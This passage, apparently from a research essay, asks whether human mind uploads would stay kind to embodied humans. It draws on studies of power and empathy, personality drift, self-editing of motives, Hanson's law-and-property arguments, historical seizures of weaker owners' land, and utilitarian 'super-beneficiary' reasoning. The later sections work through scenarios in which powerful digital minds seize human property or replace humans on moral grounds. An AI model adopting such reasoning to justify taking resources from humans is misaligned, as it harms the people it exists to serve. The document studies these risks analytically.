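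These are large effects, and the second experiment repeated the main finding of the first. But both used the same kind of students, and the design makes it hard to tell whether power changed anyone's feelings. A leader who gained 50 points took 60 from her follower if she had only one, but 20 from each if she had three, which a student might find less unfair however powerful she felt. The fourth option also offered a bigger prize, 150 points instead of 50. In the second experiment, the chance that a powerful leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when she got more followers, which could easily be due to chance. It rose to 39 percent when the bigger prize was added, so the temptation of that prize may explain much of the result.

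Embodied humans should worry about temptation as well, since a powerful upload would face a lot of it. An upload could also spread the harm much more thinly than any student could. If it took one watt from each of eight billion people, it would have the output of about eight large power stations, and perhaps nobody would notice.

Other researchers have tested whether power changes how people see others. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, reported four experiments and a correlational study. In the first experiment, 57 people recalled a time when they had power over someone or someone had power over them, then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. About a third of those who recalled having power drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with about an eighth of the others. Galinsky's team took this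 as a sign that power makes people less likely to consider another person's point of view.

This result hasn't held up. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, records one attempt and lists it as a failure. It was part of Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that tested ten well-known findings on more than 3,000 people. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and adapted it for online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American sample showed a difference in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean that power made no difference. Even if the result had replicated, it would have shown only whether people picture what others see, which is different from whether they care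 about them.

Reviews that pool many experiments suggest a smaller role for power than Bendahan's results do. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that making someone feel powerful had no significant overall effect on helping and sharing. The effect did vary with the kind of request and with whether other people could see the behaviour. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, led by management researcher Tyler Sabey. The review concludes that power acts mainly by changing how people feel, and that it amplifies the traits they already have. If so, power would make a kind upload kinder and a cruel one crueler. Bendahan's results fit this idea poorly, however, because honesty did not protect the honest students from the effects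 of power.

Some recent experiments find that power makes people more helpful. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues, in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, put 824 people in roles with either high power or high status. Those with power were more willing to help or to prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. They were compared with people whom others admired, so the experiment doesn't show that they helped more than ordinary people would have. In *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025), an experiment with 199 people, having power made participants more grateful than lacking it did, and so more ready to return a favour. An upload that no longer needed humans might have few favours to return.

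Wealth is another advantage that people suspect makes its holders care less about others. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested this in a Dutch city by misdelivering 360 letters to rich and poor households, which didn't know they were in an experiment. The envelopes visibly contained either cash or a bank transfer card that was of no use to the finder. Rich households returned many more letters than poor ones. The economists attributed most of the gap to the pressures of poverty and found no sign that the rich were more selfish. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* that, across the wider literature, people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative.

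Returning a letter costs a rich person almost nothing, so it is a fair model of an upload who could spare the Earth without noticing the loss, but a poor model of one who wants the land that a town stands on. Nobody in these studies had the power to do serious harm, and all the participants still lived among people who could punish them. The studies make it doubtful that power reliably destroys sympathy, but they can't rule out that a few centuries of unchecked power would.

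### Who approves of uploading

Uploads might lack sympathy because the people who chose to be scanned never had much of it. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, gave personality questionnaires to 1,007 English speakers on a research website, partly to measure Machiavellianism, a cold and calculating readiness to manipulate people. The participants then read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one at a time. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants who scored higher on Machiavellianism tended to approve more of what he did.

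The correlation was 0.18, so differences in Machiavellianism account for about 3 percent of the differences in approval. Suppose approval and Machiavellianism both follow bell curves, and the tenth of people who approve most upload themselves. About 9 percent of these uploads would then come from the most Machiavellian twentieth of the population, instead of 5 percent. Most of the uploads would still be fairly ordinary people.

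Sensitivity to sexual disgust was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.32. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a summary of earlier work by the same group, reports that older people condemned uploading more than younger people did, and that familiarity with science fiction also mattered. The first volunteers could therefore include young science fiction readers who are not easily disgusted, as well as schemers.

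Participants judged whether the scientist had behaved morally and whether he deserved punishment. They weren't asked whether they wanted to be uploaded or what they would do afterwards. People may approve of uploading without wanting it, and a dying person might accept a scan despite disapproving of it. Machiavellian people might also approve because they rarely condemn anybody. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) quotes Laakasuo as saying that the study isn't about people who call themselves transhumanists, who might be the keenest to upload. He still thinks it highlights a risk that callous people are more approving than average.

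The Machiavellianism result is also less firmly established than the paper's abstract implies. In the abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues call the model pre-registered, meaning that they committed to it before collecting data. But they had predicted that psychopathy would matter, and that link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted the model. They found the stronger link when they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, in an analysis they label exploratory. Results found this way often shrink in a new sample. They suggest repeating the study with transhumanists, and a survey of people who have paid to have their brains preserved after death would address the question even more directly.

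### Long lives and separation

An upload with good backups could live for thousands of subjective years, and nobody knows whether a person's character would stay the same for that long. The longest human records aren't encouraging. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) traced Scots whose teachers had rated their characters at 14, and 174 of them agreed to new ratings at 77. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated. But different people made the ratings at each age, using brief scales, and none of the six traits was kindness. Studies over shorter periods find much more stability in adults, who on average become somewhat more agreeable as they age.

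What happens after that depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the correlation between how kind someone is now and how kind she will be in 50 years is 0.5. If each further 50 years weakens it in the same proportion, then after *t* years it is

0.5^(*t*/50)

After 500 years the correlation is 0.001, so her kindness today would be practically useless for predicting her kindness then. If part of her character is permanent, the correlation would level off somewhere above zero. It is hard to tell which is right from data on lives of ordinary length. Even if such drift left the average unchanged, as it might among the Bobs, it would erase the benefit of having chosen kind people to scan.

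According to the 2026 memo, early emulations could run at up to about five times human speed, so even the fastest would take about a century to live through 500 subjective years.

Uploads might lose touch with embodied people much sooner. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it, with a correlation of about −0.21. Much of this could be because tolerant people seek out more contact. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues found only 27 experiments that had assigned contact at random and checked the results at least a day later. Most showed some benefit, but none dealt with racial or ethnic prejudice among adults over 25. If contact does help, uploads who spoke only to other uploads would probably think somewhat worse of humans over time. They would start with an advantage that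 no group in these studies had, because they would all remember being embodied humans.

### Rewriting one's own motives

Someone who cares about other people has a reason to keep caring. If a surgeon offered a kind woman an operation that would make her enjoy hurting children, she would refuse, because she doesn't want children to get hurt. A kind upload should refuse a similar edit for the same reason.

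Small edits to a mind are harder to refuse than large ones. In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that made him 1 percent more willing to commit murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money and the pill would hardly change him, but he would be slightly less opposed to murder when he considered a second pill. An upload who gave up 1 percent of her remaining concern for others in each of 300 edits would have about 5 percent of it left. She might have decent reasons for each edit. For example, an uploaded nurse who can't sleep after a bad shift could turn her compassion down a little to be fit for work the next day. Alexander's remedy is to set a limit in advance and give someone else the power to enforce it. An upload could, for instance, give her sister control over the edits.

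The same technology could make people kinder. In 2014 Cédric Hysek and colleagues gave 32 healthy volunteers the drug MDMA on one occasion and a placebo on another. On MDMA the volunteers reported more empathy and were more generous in a test with money, though the effect on generosity was clearest in the men. The study was small and the change lasted only hours, but the results suggest that ordinary brains can produce more sympathy than they usually do. An upload who knew what the drug changed in the brain might be able to make the same changes permanent.

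An uploaded person who could reduce her own empathy might not want to. In 2008, Jason Riis and colleagues asked young people which abilities they would take a pill to improve. Many would have liked a better memory. They were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered central to who they were, and kindness and empathy were among the most central. The questions were hypothetical and didn't cover reducing a trait, but people who won't become kinder because they want to remain themselves should also hesitate to become colder. This reluctance would protect uploads against a sudden large change better than against many small ones.

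Stronger sympathy wouldn't automatically make uploads benevolent toward humans, either. An upload who had tripled her compassion might find it unbearable to let an old man refuse treatment, and might treat him by force unless she had also strengthened her respect for his choices.

### Observing emulations over time

Research on animals could answer part of this question long before anyone scans a person. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put rats in an arena where a cagemate was trapped in a small tube, and 23 of 30 learned to open the tube's door and free it. Critics think the rats may only have wanted company. Either way, scientists could emulate a rat that had done this many times, give it a simulated body and a simulated cagemate, and see whether it still opened the door. They could repeat the test without the signals from its body, or with slightly different rules for learning.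 If the emulation solved mazes as well as the living rat had but ignored the cagemate, that would be the first direct evidence for the fear described in the forum essay.

According to the 2026 memo, researchers would probably test at least one complete mouse emulation before scanning a human, and perhaps emulations of several species, including monkeys. The memo estimates that the mouse stage would take two to four months and lists long-term behaviour as especially hard to check. A few months of testing might reveal gross errors but would be too short to catch a slow loss of interest in other animals. A mouse also can't say what it feels, and it doesn't have to decide whether land should be used for data centres or people's homes.

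Human emulations would eventually need their own tests. Friends could talk to an upload every month for years, without seeing its earlier results, and compare its answers with those the original gave before the scan. A mistake in the shared rules of learning should soon show up, since every upload would have it. Failures in only some uploads would take a larger sample to find. If *n* uploads all kept their sympathy throughout the test, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence), or one in ten for 30 uploads.

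Watching 30 uploads for 20 subjective years would take four years at five times human speed and cost about $21 billion at the memo's lowest price. Some of the uploads would need real power over somebody, because good behaviour by people who can't do any harm is weak evidence, but few ethics committees would let them have it. By the end, the oldest upload would have lived only 20 years as software. Extending the study to a century would take another 16 years, and companies would probably have started scanning customers by then.

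## Whether law and property would protect embodied humans

Decades of tests on uploads' sympathy would matter less if embodied humans could live safely beside uploads who had none. People in large cities already live safely among millions of strangers who care nothing for them, because nearly all of those strangers obey the law. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that shared law could protect humans from uploads in the same way.

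### Living on investments

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) begins with the fall in wages that Shulman also expects. Investors would lend uploads the money to make copies, and the copies would repay the loans from their earnings. Embodied workers couldn't live on the wages these copies would accept, so they would lose their jobs. Hanson thought janitors would keep theirs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

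Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, because far more work would get done. Humans who owned shares in the companies that lend to uploads could therefore gain more from their investments than they lost in wages. Hanson advised readers to prepare by buying mutual funds and property, and even looking for ways to sell fractions of their future wages.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says it is reasonable to hope that embodied humans will become the retirees of the upload economy, since they would start out owning everything it grew from. Caplan quotes the passage in a 2016 review on the economics site Econlib. Nobody today kills pensioners and divides up their savings, partly because people have parents and friends among them and partly because it would endanger the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Uploads wouldn't expect to become embodied, but many would expect to retire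 when their skills went out of date, and would then be vulnerable in much the same way as humans.

Self-interest alone could make uploads respect property. Suppose an upload called Victor despises embodied people and wants the field next to his data centre, which belongs to a widow. The same land registry holds her deed and his. Victor offers to buy the field, because if a court gave it to him on the grounds that she is too slow and weak to defend it, a faster neighbour could ask the same court for his data centre.

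Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among very capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree choosing a country asks about prices, friends and crime, and hardly cares how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson was writing about robots in general, but the comparison suits uploads at least as well, because uploads would already know the law. He also warns that newcomers to a country might vote to overturn the law its residents depend on, and that very unhappy newcomers might revolt.

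The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law could restrain powerful minds that lack empathy. It treats law as a promise by nearly everyone to side with anyone a stronger party tries to dominate. A plotter who wants to rob a minority has to win over the holders of most of society's power, and anyone he approaches may report him. If he succeeds, everyone learns that a majority can get away with robbing a minority, so his own supporters have to worry about being next. This protection fails if one party is stronger than all the others combined, as one of Shulman's superorganisms might be.

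### How rich the retirees would be

Embodied humans could own a shrinking share of the economy and still become extremely rich. Suppose they start with all the capital, their investments grow as fast as the economy, and they consume a fraction *c* of their holdings each time the economy doubles. After *n* doublings,

human share of capital = (1 − *c*)ⁿ

human wealth compared with the start = 2ⁿ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ

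The following arithmetic is this report's, not Hanson's. If humans consume 5 percent of their wealth at each doubling, after 20 doublings they would own about 36 percent of an economy a million times larger. A family that began with $50,000 would have nearly $19 billion. At the one-month doubling time Hanson assumes in *The Age of Em*, this would take less than two years. Humans would also have far more wealth that could be taken from them.

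| Consumed at each doubling | Humans' share after 20 doublings | Humans' wealth compared with the start | What uploads would gain by taking it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 376,000 times | 56% |
| 10% | 12% | 127,000 times | 14% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 12,000 times | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | the same | 0.0001% |

Suppose Victor can join a plot to seize everything humans own, and the plotters will divide it among uploads in proportion to their wealth. If humans' share is *s*, his wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). But he now runs some extra risk, *q*, that a later majority will strip him of everything in the same way. On average he gains only if

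*q* < *s*

If humans own 36 percent of the economy, Victor should join the robbery unless he thinks the risk to himself, *q*, is more than 36 percent. If they own 1.2 percent, a risk of 1.2 percent is enough to deter him. Humans might therefore be safer if they spent or gave away more of their wealth, and they could still end up 12,000 times richer than when they started. But if Victor is sure that only people with bodies would be robbed, *q* is zero and even a tiny share is worth stealing.

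These figures are averages, and the poorest half of the world's adults own only about 2 percent of all wealth. Someone with no savings would still have none after 20 doublings, and would also have lost her job. Hanson would rather governments tax uploads to compensate such people than forbid copying. But he says especially heavy taxes might be unwise, because they could help provoke a revolt. Most uploads would be poor, so the tax would take money from them to support relatively rich people.

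Humans could also lose out in the market without anyone breaking the law. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson grants that richer newcomers could outbid people for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. He thinks modest savings and secure property would protect people from anything worse, and mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep. Horses had no savings to protect them. But modest savings might not be enough for people, because farmland is scarce too. If uploads bought it for solar panels, bread would become more expensive, and people with few investments could go hungry.

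### Whether uploads would keep to the rules

Caplan thinks Hanson's argument is much weaker than it looks, because uploads would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of them had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humans' property, he puts the chance for the whole year at around 40 percent. This corresponds to about 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 0.39. (Caplan himself expects docile uploads and no seizure.)

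Hanson replied that Caplan had read more reassurance into the book than it offered. He said that offering a reasonable hope was different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would happen after the upload era, which might last a year or two. In a second post on Econlib, Caplan answered that humans would probably be wiped out within the first year of that era, and asked what was wrong with his argument.

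Caplan gives no evidence for the 0.5 percent. He also treats every generation as equally likely to break the rules, though an old and familiar rule might be safer than a new one. But he is right that the rules would have to be extraordinarily reliable. To keep the risk down to 1 percent a year, each of the 100 generations could have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seizing humans' property. At 30 years per generation, that means an average of at most one seizure every 300,000 subjective years, about as long as our species has existed. Slower uploads would pose much less risk. At five times human speed, the highest speed predicted for early emulations in the 2026 memo, a 0.5 percent risk per generation comes to less than 0.1 percent a year.

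Chalmers asked why minds far more powerful than humans would obey human law. He suggested that their own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson responds by proposing that we enforce retirement and inheritance contracts so consistently that they become part of the foundations of the law. Later generations would then hesitate to break them for fear of undermining other contracts. He admits that this wouldn't work in every case, but thinks it is easier than trying to prove that no future mind will ever have bad values.

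Chalmers responded that humans might have too little to offer such minds, and that minds with values unlike ours might not care about legal stability. Uploads would at least start with human values, but he added that this might not be enough, given how invading societies have treated indigenous ones.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends the objection. It argues that two powerful AIs could respect each other's property without pretending that humans own most of the Earth, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without getting a reputation as a thief. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It argues that the human residents would very likely take over eventually, though nobody could say when.

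The comparison to mice is weaker for uploads than for AIs, because embodied humans can read a deed and hire a lawyer. An upload who robs his embodied cousin will also look like a thief to any other upload with embodied cousins, and his title to his computers may come from the same courts as her title to her property. But he could get a new title from a court that served only uploads. Such a court might be easy for uploads to set up, because they could test saved copies of one another before making a deal, and so establish a kind of trust that embodied humans couldn't share.

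Uploads could also drain humans' wealth without violating their legal property rights. The risk researcher Seth Baum objects that uploads smarter than humans would find ways to take humans' income. Caplan compares embodied humans to majority shareholders, who are in charge of a car company without ever assembling a car. Hanson, replying to a reader under Caplan's review, asked how much control shareholders have over large companies today. If uploaded managers took an extra 5 percent of their clients' holdings at each doubling, after 20 doublings the clients would have 36 percent of what they would otherwise have had.

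A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* suggests that hyperinflation could wipe out humans' old wealth. By November 1923, a dollar cost 4.2 trillion German marks, up from about four before the First World War. Retired Germans with money in the bank still owned their savings, but could buy almost nothing with them.

Retirees can partly protect themselves without being clever by owning a small piece of every company, because rival investors have already bid each share up or down to roughly what it is worth. Humans could also hire auditors from one copy-clan to check on managers from another. Neither protection would help much if all the managers agreed to change the rules.

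### What happened to weaker owners in the past

Rich societies have sometimes kept promises to people who could not enforce them. Irene Triplett's father fought in the American Civil War, which ended in 1865. Because she was disabled, the US government paid her a $73.13 monthly pension for his service until she died in 2020.

Some royal families have also kept an income after losing their power. In 1760 George III handed the revenue from the Crown's lands to Parliament in return for a fixed annual payment, and his successors still receive public money that Parliament could stop. Germany deposed its princes in 1918, and in a 1926 referendum 14.5 million people voted to take the princes' estates without compensation, while fewer than 600,000 voted against. The measure failed because it needed the support of half the electorate and most people stayed at home. Opponents had warned that if the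 state could seize a palace, it could seize anyone's property, which is close to the fear that is supposed to restrain Victor.

Law and property haven't always protected royal families. The Bolsheviks shot the last tsar and his family in 1918, and most of the European monarchies that existed in 1900 are gone.

The Cherokee in the 1830s had farms, a newspaper, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. But Georgia wanted their land. It barred them from testifying against most white people in court and gave their land to white settlers by lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia kept enforcing them. In 1838 federal troops began driving about 16,000 Cherokee west, and thousands of them died.

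An 1868 treaty promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there six years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land without the signatures the treaty required. By the time the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation in 1980, everyone who had signed the treaty was dead. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

Kinship explains part of the difference between these cases. Pensioners are the parents of voters, and voters expect to grow old themselves, whereas few white Georgians had Cherokee relatives. Dependence also mattered, because Europeans had more reason to keep their treaties while they needed Native Americans as trading partners and military allies than they did once they mainly wanted the land. And when Congress took the Black Hills, white farmers didn't have to worry about their own deeds, because the taking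 clearly applied only to Native Americans.

Sharing institutions with one's neighbours doesn't always protect a minority. German Jews in 1933 used the same courts and banks as other Germans, and many had non-Jewish husbands or wives. The Nazi government stripped them of citizenship in 1935, made them register their property in 1938, seized it, and murdered most of those who hadn't escaped. It did this by enforcing a distinction of ancestry that many Germans had stopped caring about, and a government of uploads could tell even more easily who has a body.

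Embodied humans would at first be more like pensioners, because they would have relatives among the uploads and share a legal system with them. They could become more like the Cherokee once uploads no longer needed them and had no close embodied relatives left. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for the first human lifetime after uploading begins, unless uploads run so fast that thousands of their generations pass in that time.

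### Votes, copies and borders

Uploads who outnumbered humans could vote to take what they wanted. Another commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs offer lifelong support to everyone who now needs oxygen, and the commenter asks on what grounds ten billion humans could object. Property law wouldn't help the humans, since nobody owns the air.

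Bostrom and Shulman argue that one vote per person doesn't fit with unlimited copying. A clan of 1,000 uploads that doubled every month would outnumber an electorate of 50 million within 16 months. A society could limit how fast uploads copy themselves or change how it counts their votes.

Limits on copying would also slow the fall in wages and give the courts time to adapt. But every country with enough computers would have to enforce them, and Hanson noted in 1994 that people might copy uploads in secret, perhaps using encryption to hide them. Uploads might reasonably see such limits as restrictions on having families, which few embodied people would accept for themselves.

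Dearnaley would give each original person one vote, however many copies of that person are running. A clan would then gain no votes by making a million copies, and Chalmers's BioDave and DigiDave would have to share one. This would protect embodied humans very well for as long as uploads accepted it. But if a trillion uploads all descended from 1,000 people, they would have 1,000 votes between them, while eight billion humans could vote to double the price of the electricity that keeps the uploads alive. After centuries of separate experience, many of the copies would disagree with whoever cast their vote. Hanson thought large copy families could find obvious representatives in a legislature, but also that sharply segregated groups are the ones that tend to rebel.

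A veto for embodied humans might cause less resentment than taking away nearly all of the uploads' votes. Switzerland changes its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons both agree. Similarly, changes to the atmosphere or to property law could require a majority of uploads and a majority of embodied humans. Uploads would keep their votes on everything else. But this would write the distinction between the two groups into the constitution, and anyone who wanted to rob one group could use that distinction to do it.

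Caviola suggests separate jurisdictions, so that humans and digital minds each govern themselves. Fast uploads then wouldn't have to wait for a human parliament, and humans wouldn't have their laws changed overnight.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against a separate territory for humans, because everyone could see where the law's protection might stop. Uploads could attack that territory with little reason to fear that other uploads would be next. The Cherokee had their own territory and government, and neither saved them. *Seek Peace, Not Values* also recommends living intermingled and using the same institutions to settle disputes within and between groups.

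Small separate states sometimes survive. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and still makes its own laws, although it could hardly resist an invasion by either neighbour. It also uses the Swiss franc and shares a customs area with Switzerland. A human territory might do best with a similar mixture, deciding for itself about noise, building and schools while property disputes went to courts that uploads also relied on.

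### Evidence that the rules could last

A long record of uploads leaving humans' property alone would be the most direct evidence, but it would take too long to collect. If 100 generations of uploads passed in a year and none seized anything, the risk could still be as high as about 3 percent per generation, by the same 3/*n* rule as for the test uploads. To show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, people would have to watch about 30,000 generations, which would take 300 years of outside time at that rate.

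People could learn more from one case in which uploads obey the law against their own interests than from a thousand years in which no upload wanted a farm. Suppose an embodied farmer sues a powerful clan before an uploaded judge and wins. If the clan gives back her land when it could easily have kept it, it has obeyed a court that ruled against it, which Georgia refused to do in 1832.

Land prices could also provide a warning that embodied humans' property rights were at risk. If a field earns its owner 4 percent a year, a 1 percent yearly risk of losing it should cut what an embodied buyer will pay by about a fifth. An upload who didn't face that risk would still pay the full price. A widening gap between the two offers would mean that buyers expected the law to stop protecting embodied owners, even if politicians promised otherwise.

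It would be harder to find out whether uploads would still obey the law once humans could no longer punish them. One town could try handing its power station to uploads while other towns kept theirs. The uploads would know that the rest of the country could still retaliate, so their good behaviour would be only moderately reassuring.

Where uploads keep their retirement savings may be the most useful sign of whether the law would go on protecting embodied humans' property. An upload whose pension is in the same fund as an embodied nurse's would lose money if somebody emptied the fund. If uploads began moving their savings into funds that held no human money, embodied humans would have reason to worry, and they would want to know while they still owned the power stations that uploads need to run.

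## Whether uploads would have good moral reasons to put humans second

Courts and shared pension funds restrain uploads who want to take what humans have. An upload with a strong conscience might need restraint too, because she could decide, after honest thought, that a valley or a power station should go to other uploads. Embodied humans would find it hard to argue with her, because she would be acting on principle and might be right.

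### Whether more intelligent uploads would be more moral

If Kant was right that a fully rational being is also fully moral, enhancing uploads' minds might improve their characters. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes how an explosion of intelligence could then bring an explosion of morality and produce "supermoral" minds. But he notes that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, so a mind could become brilliant at physics and business without becoming any more moral.

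Embodied humans might do better if Hume was right than if Kant was, although Kant's view sounds more comforting. If Hume was right, an upload's affections could survive any increase in her intelligence. On Kant's view, Chalmers points out, a more intelligent mind might reject its earlier values as irrational. An impartial reasoner might, for example, give up a special fondness for her relatives or for the species she used to belong to.

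Chalmers presumes that supermoral minds would be benign, but a perfectly impartial mind would side with humans only if they had the better moral case. Chalmers himself distinguishes what would be good for us from what would be good from a neutral standpoint. He thinks replacing all humans with other minds would plausibly be bad for us, yet someone could argue that it would be good from the neutral standpoint, at least if more intelligent and complex lives are worth more. He calls our chances of survival "at best unclear" if a powerful mind valued humans only because it valued all conscious life.

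Kant's ethics would protect humans, since it forbids using any rational being merely as a means. But a supermoral mind would follow whichever morality is correct, and philosophers haven't agreed on which that is.

### Getting more well-being from the same resources

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to it by imagining "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from whatever they consume than anyone else loses. Utilitarians would have to sacrifice everybody to them. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that digital minds could be like this. They think "monster" is insulting, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources.

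They describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, and three of them are open to an unmodified upload. Uploads can multiply quickly, so their combined interests can soon outweigh ours. Each may eventually cost less to keep, since a simulated house is cheaper than a real one. An upload can also pay to run faster, which lets her go on turning money into more life long after an embodied millionaire has run out of ways to do so. She doesn't get more life per dollar, though, because the cost rises with the speed.

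The other six ways would mostly require editing an upload or building a new kind of mind:

- **More frequent pleasure.** Boredom and tolerance wear down human enjoyment, and a digital mind could do without them.
- **More intense pleasure.** A few seconds in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and an engineer could even them up.
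- **Preferences that are easy to satisfy.** A mind could want there to be at least fourteen stars.
- **Stronger preferences.** This is the most doubtful of the nine, because nobody has an agreed way to compare the strength of two people's desires.
- **More of the things that some philosophers think make a life go well.** These include knowledge, achievement and deep friendships.
- **A different size of mind.** It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at producing well-being.

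An upload who made all these changes might no longer be the person who was scanned, which is a reason for her to stop early.

Suppose a power station produces 10 megawatts, an embodied person needs 10 kilowatts, including food, heating and transport, and an upload needs 100 watts. The station can support a village of 1,000 people or 100,000 uploads. If a year of life is equally good for everyone, the uploads get 100 times as much well-being from the same power. An upload who counted each villager's well-being 50 times as heavily as an upload's would still give the power to the uploads.

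At first, though, humans would be the super-beneficiaries. A year of emulated life at human speed costs about $175 million at the 2026 memo's lowest price. A human who lives on $20,000 a year gets almost 9,000 times as much life for the same money. If the cost of emulation halved every two years, uploads would overtake humans after about 26 years.

Even then, letting the villagers die wouldn't produce the most well-being. If the uploads scanned them instead, the villagers would need only 100 kilowatts in total, which leaves enough power for 99,000 other uploads. An upload who cared only about total well-being, and who thought that people survive scanning, should therefore want to upload everyone. Her concern for the villagers' welfare would make her a tyrant, because she should want to upload them by force if they refused.

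### People who don't exist yet

An upload could reject this reasoning by denying that anyone has a duty to create happy people. If the 100,000 uploads don't exist yet, they lose nothing by never existing, whereas the villagers have a great deal to lose. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view because it holds that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody.

The village can't rely on this objection for long because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, it no longer applies once the super-beneficiaries exist. Companies may have created them for work. The objection also doesn't apply to existing uploads that could run faster. In the example, 1,000 of them could use the village's power to live 100 years in one. A strict person-affecting view also does little for humanity in the long run, because the villagers' great-grandchildren don't exist yet either. Most people reject the strict view,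 since it gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations.

Even without utilitarianism, ordinary ideas of fairness can put humans second. If a country shares $1 trillion a year equally among 50 million embodied citizens, each gets $20,000. If 950 million uploads then become citizens, everyone gets $1,000. An upload who needs $200 a year can live comfortably on that, but an embodied citizen with no other income would starve. The government could divide the money by need instead, but it would have to explain why it spends 100 times as much on keeping an embodied citizen alive as on an upload. Shulman and Bostrom think the country would have to favour humans or limit how fast uploads copy themselves. They argue that such limits could be fair if we would accept similar limits on humans who could have a baby every few minutes.

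### The same values from the other side

Uploads wouldn't need unusual values to find humans too expensive to support. Caviola thinks that minds with ordinary human morals might sacrifice us. He asks how we would treat a group of people who could live good lives only at enormous cost, say a trillion dollars. We would help them up to a point, but if the cost was high enough, he thinks we might decide to reduce their numbers humanely or phase them out. He uses the example to show how embodied humans might look to an upload, and doesn't recommend treating people this way.

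If the trillion dollars is the price per person per year, a little over a hundred such people would use up everything the world produces. Hardly anyone would pay that. Health services already refuse some drugs because they cost too much for the healthy life they add, and most people accept this, even if reluctantly, without being utilitarians.

But the people in Caviola's example need a gift, while many embodied humans would only ask to keep their own land and air. Caviola also imagines a small, peaceful country that wastes its own resources, spending trillions on each inhabitant while people elsewhere go hungry. I think ordinary morality is unclear about this case.

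Some people would say the country may do as it likes with its own property, and others would want to pressure it to share. Uploads with human values would presumably disagree about us in the same way. Those who wanted us to use less would probably try discouraging births long before they considered killing anyone.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would get about 99.99 percent of what she wants. Ordinary humans might get more than 90 percent of what they want, because even their small share of such a rich civilisation would be far more than humanity owns today.

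This is again the argument that uploads could be kind to humans at little sacrifice, and a strict utilitarian could resist it. In a civilisation of 10¹⁵ uploads, 0.01 percent of the resources could support another 100 billion. That is a tiny fraction, but an upload who counts lives will think that humans are keeping 100 billion people from existing. She might still leave us our share because of moral uncertainty. If she is 90 percent sure that only total well-being matters, she still sees a one in ten chance that destroying humanity would be a terrible wrong, and she can avoid that risk by giving up 0.01 percent of the resources.

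Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the compromise. They ask whether it is wrong to design someone's preferences this way, and say it might be acceptable because a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and because a well-designed mind might hold these without inner conflict. Neither reason works well for uploads, because the scanned person already has preferences that the programmer could leave alone, and new ones might clash with the rest of her character.

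### Whether some uploads would have a higher moral status

Humans could also come second because they had a lower moral status, however much they enjoyed life. Most people would save a man from a fire before a dog, even if the dog was happier, because they think the man has a higher moral status. Perhaps a greatly enhanced upload would have a higher status than a human.

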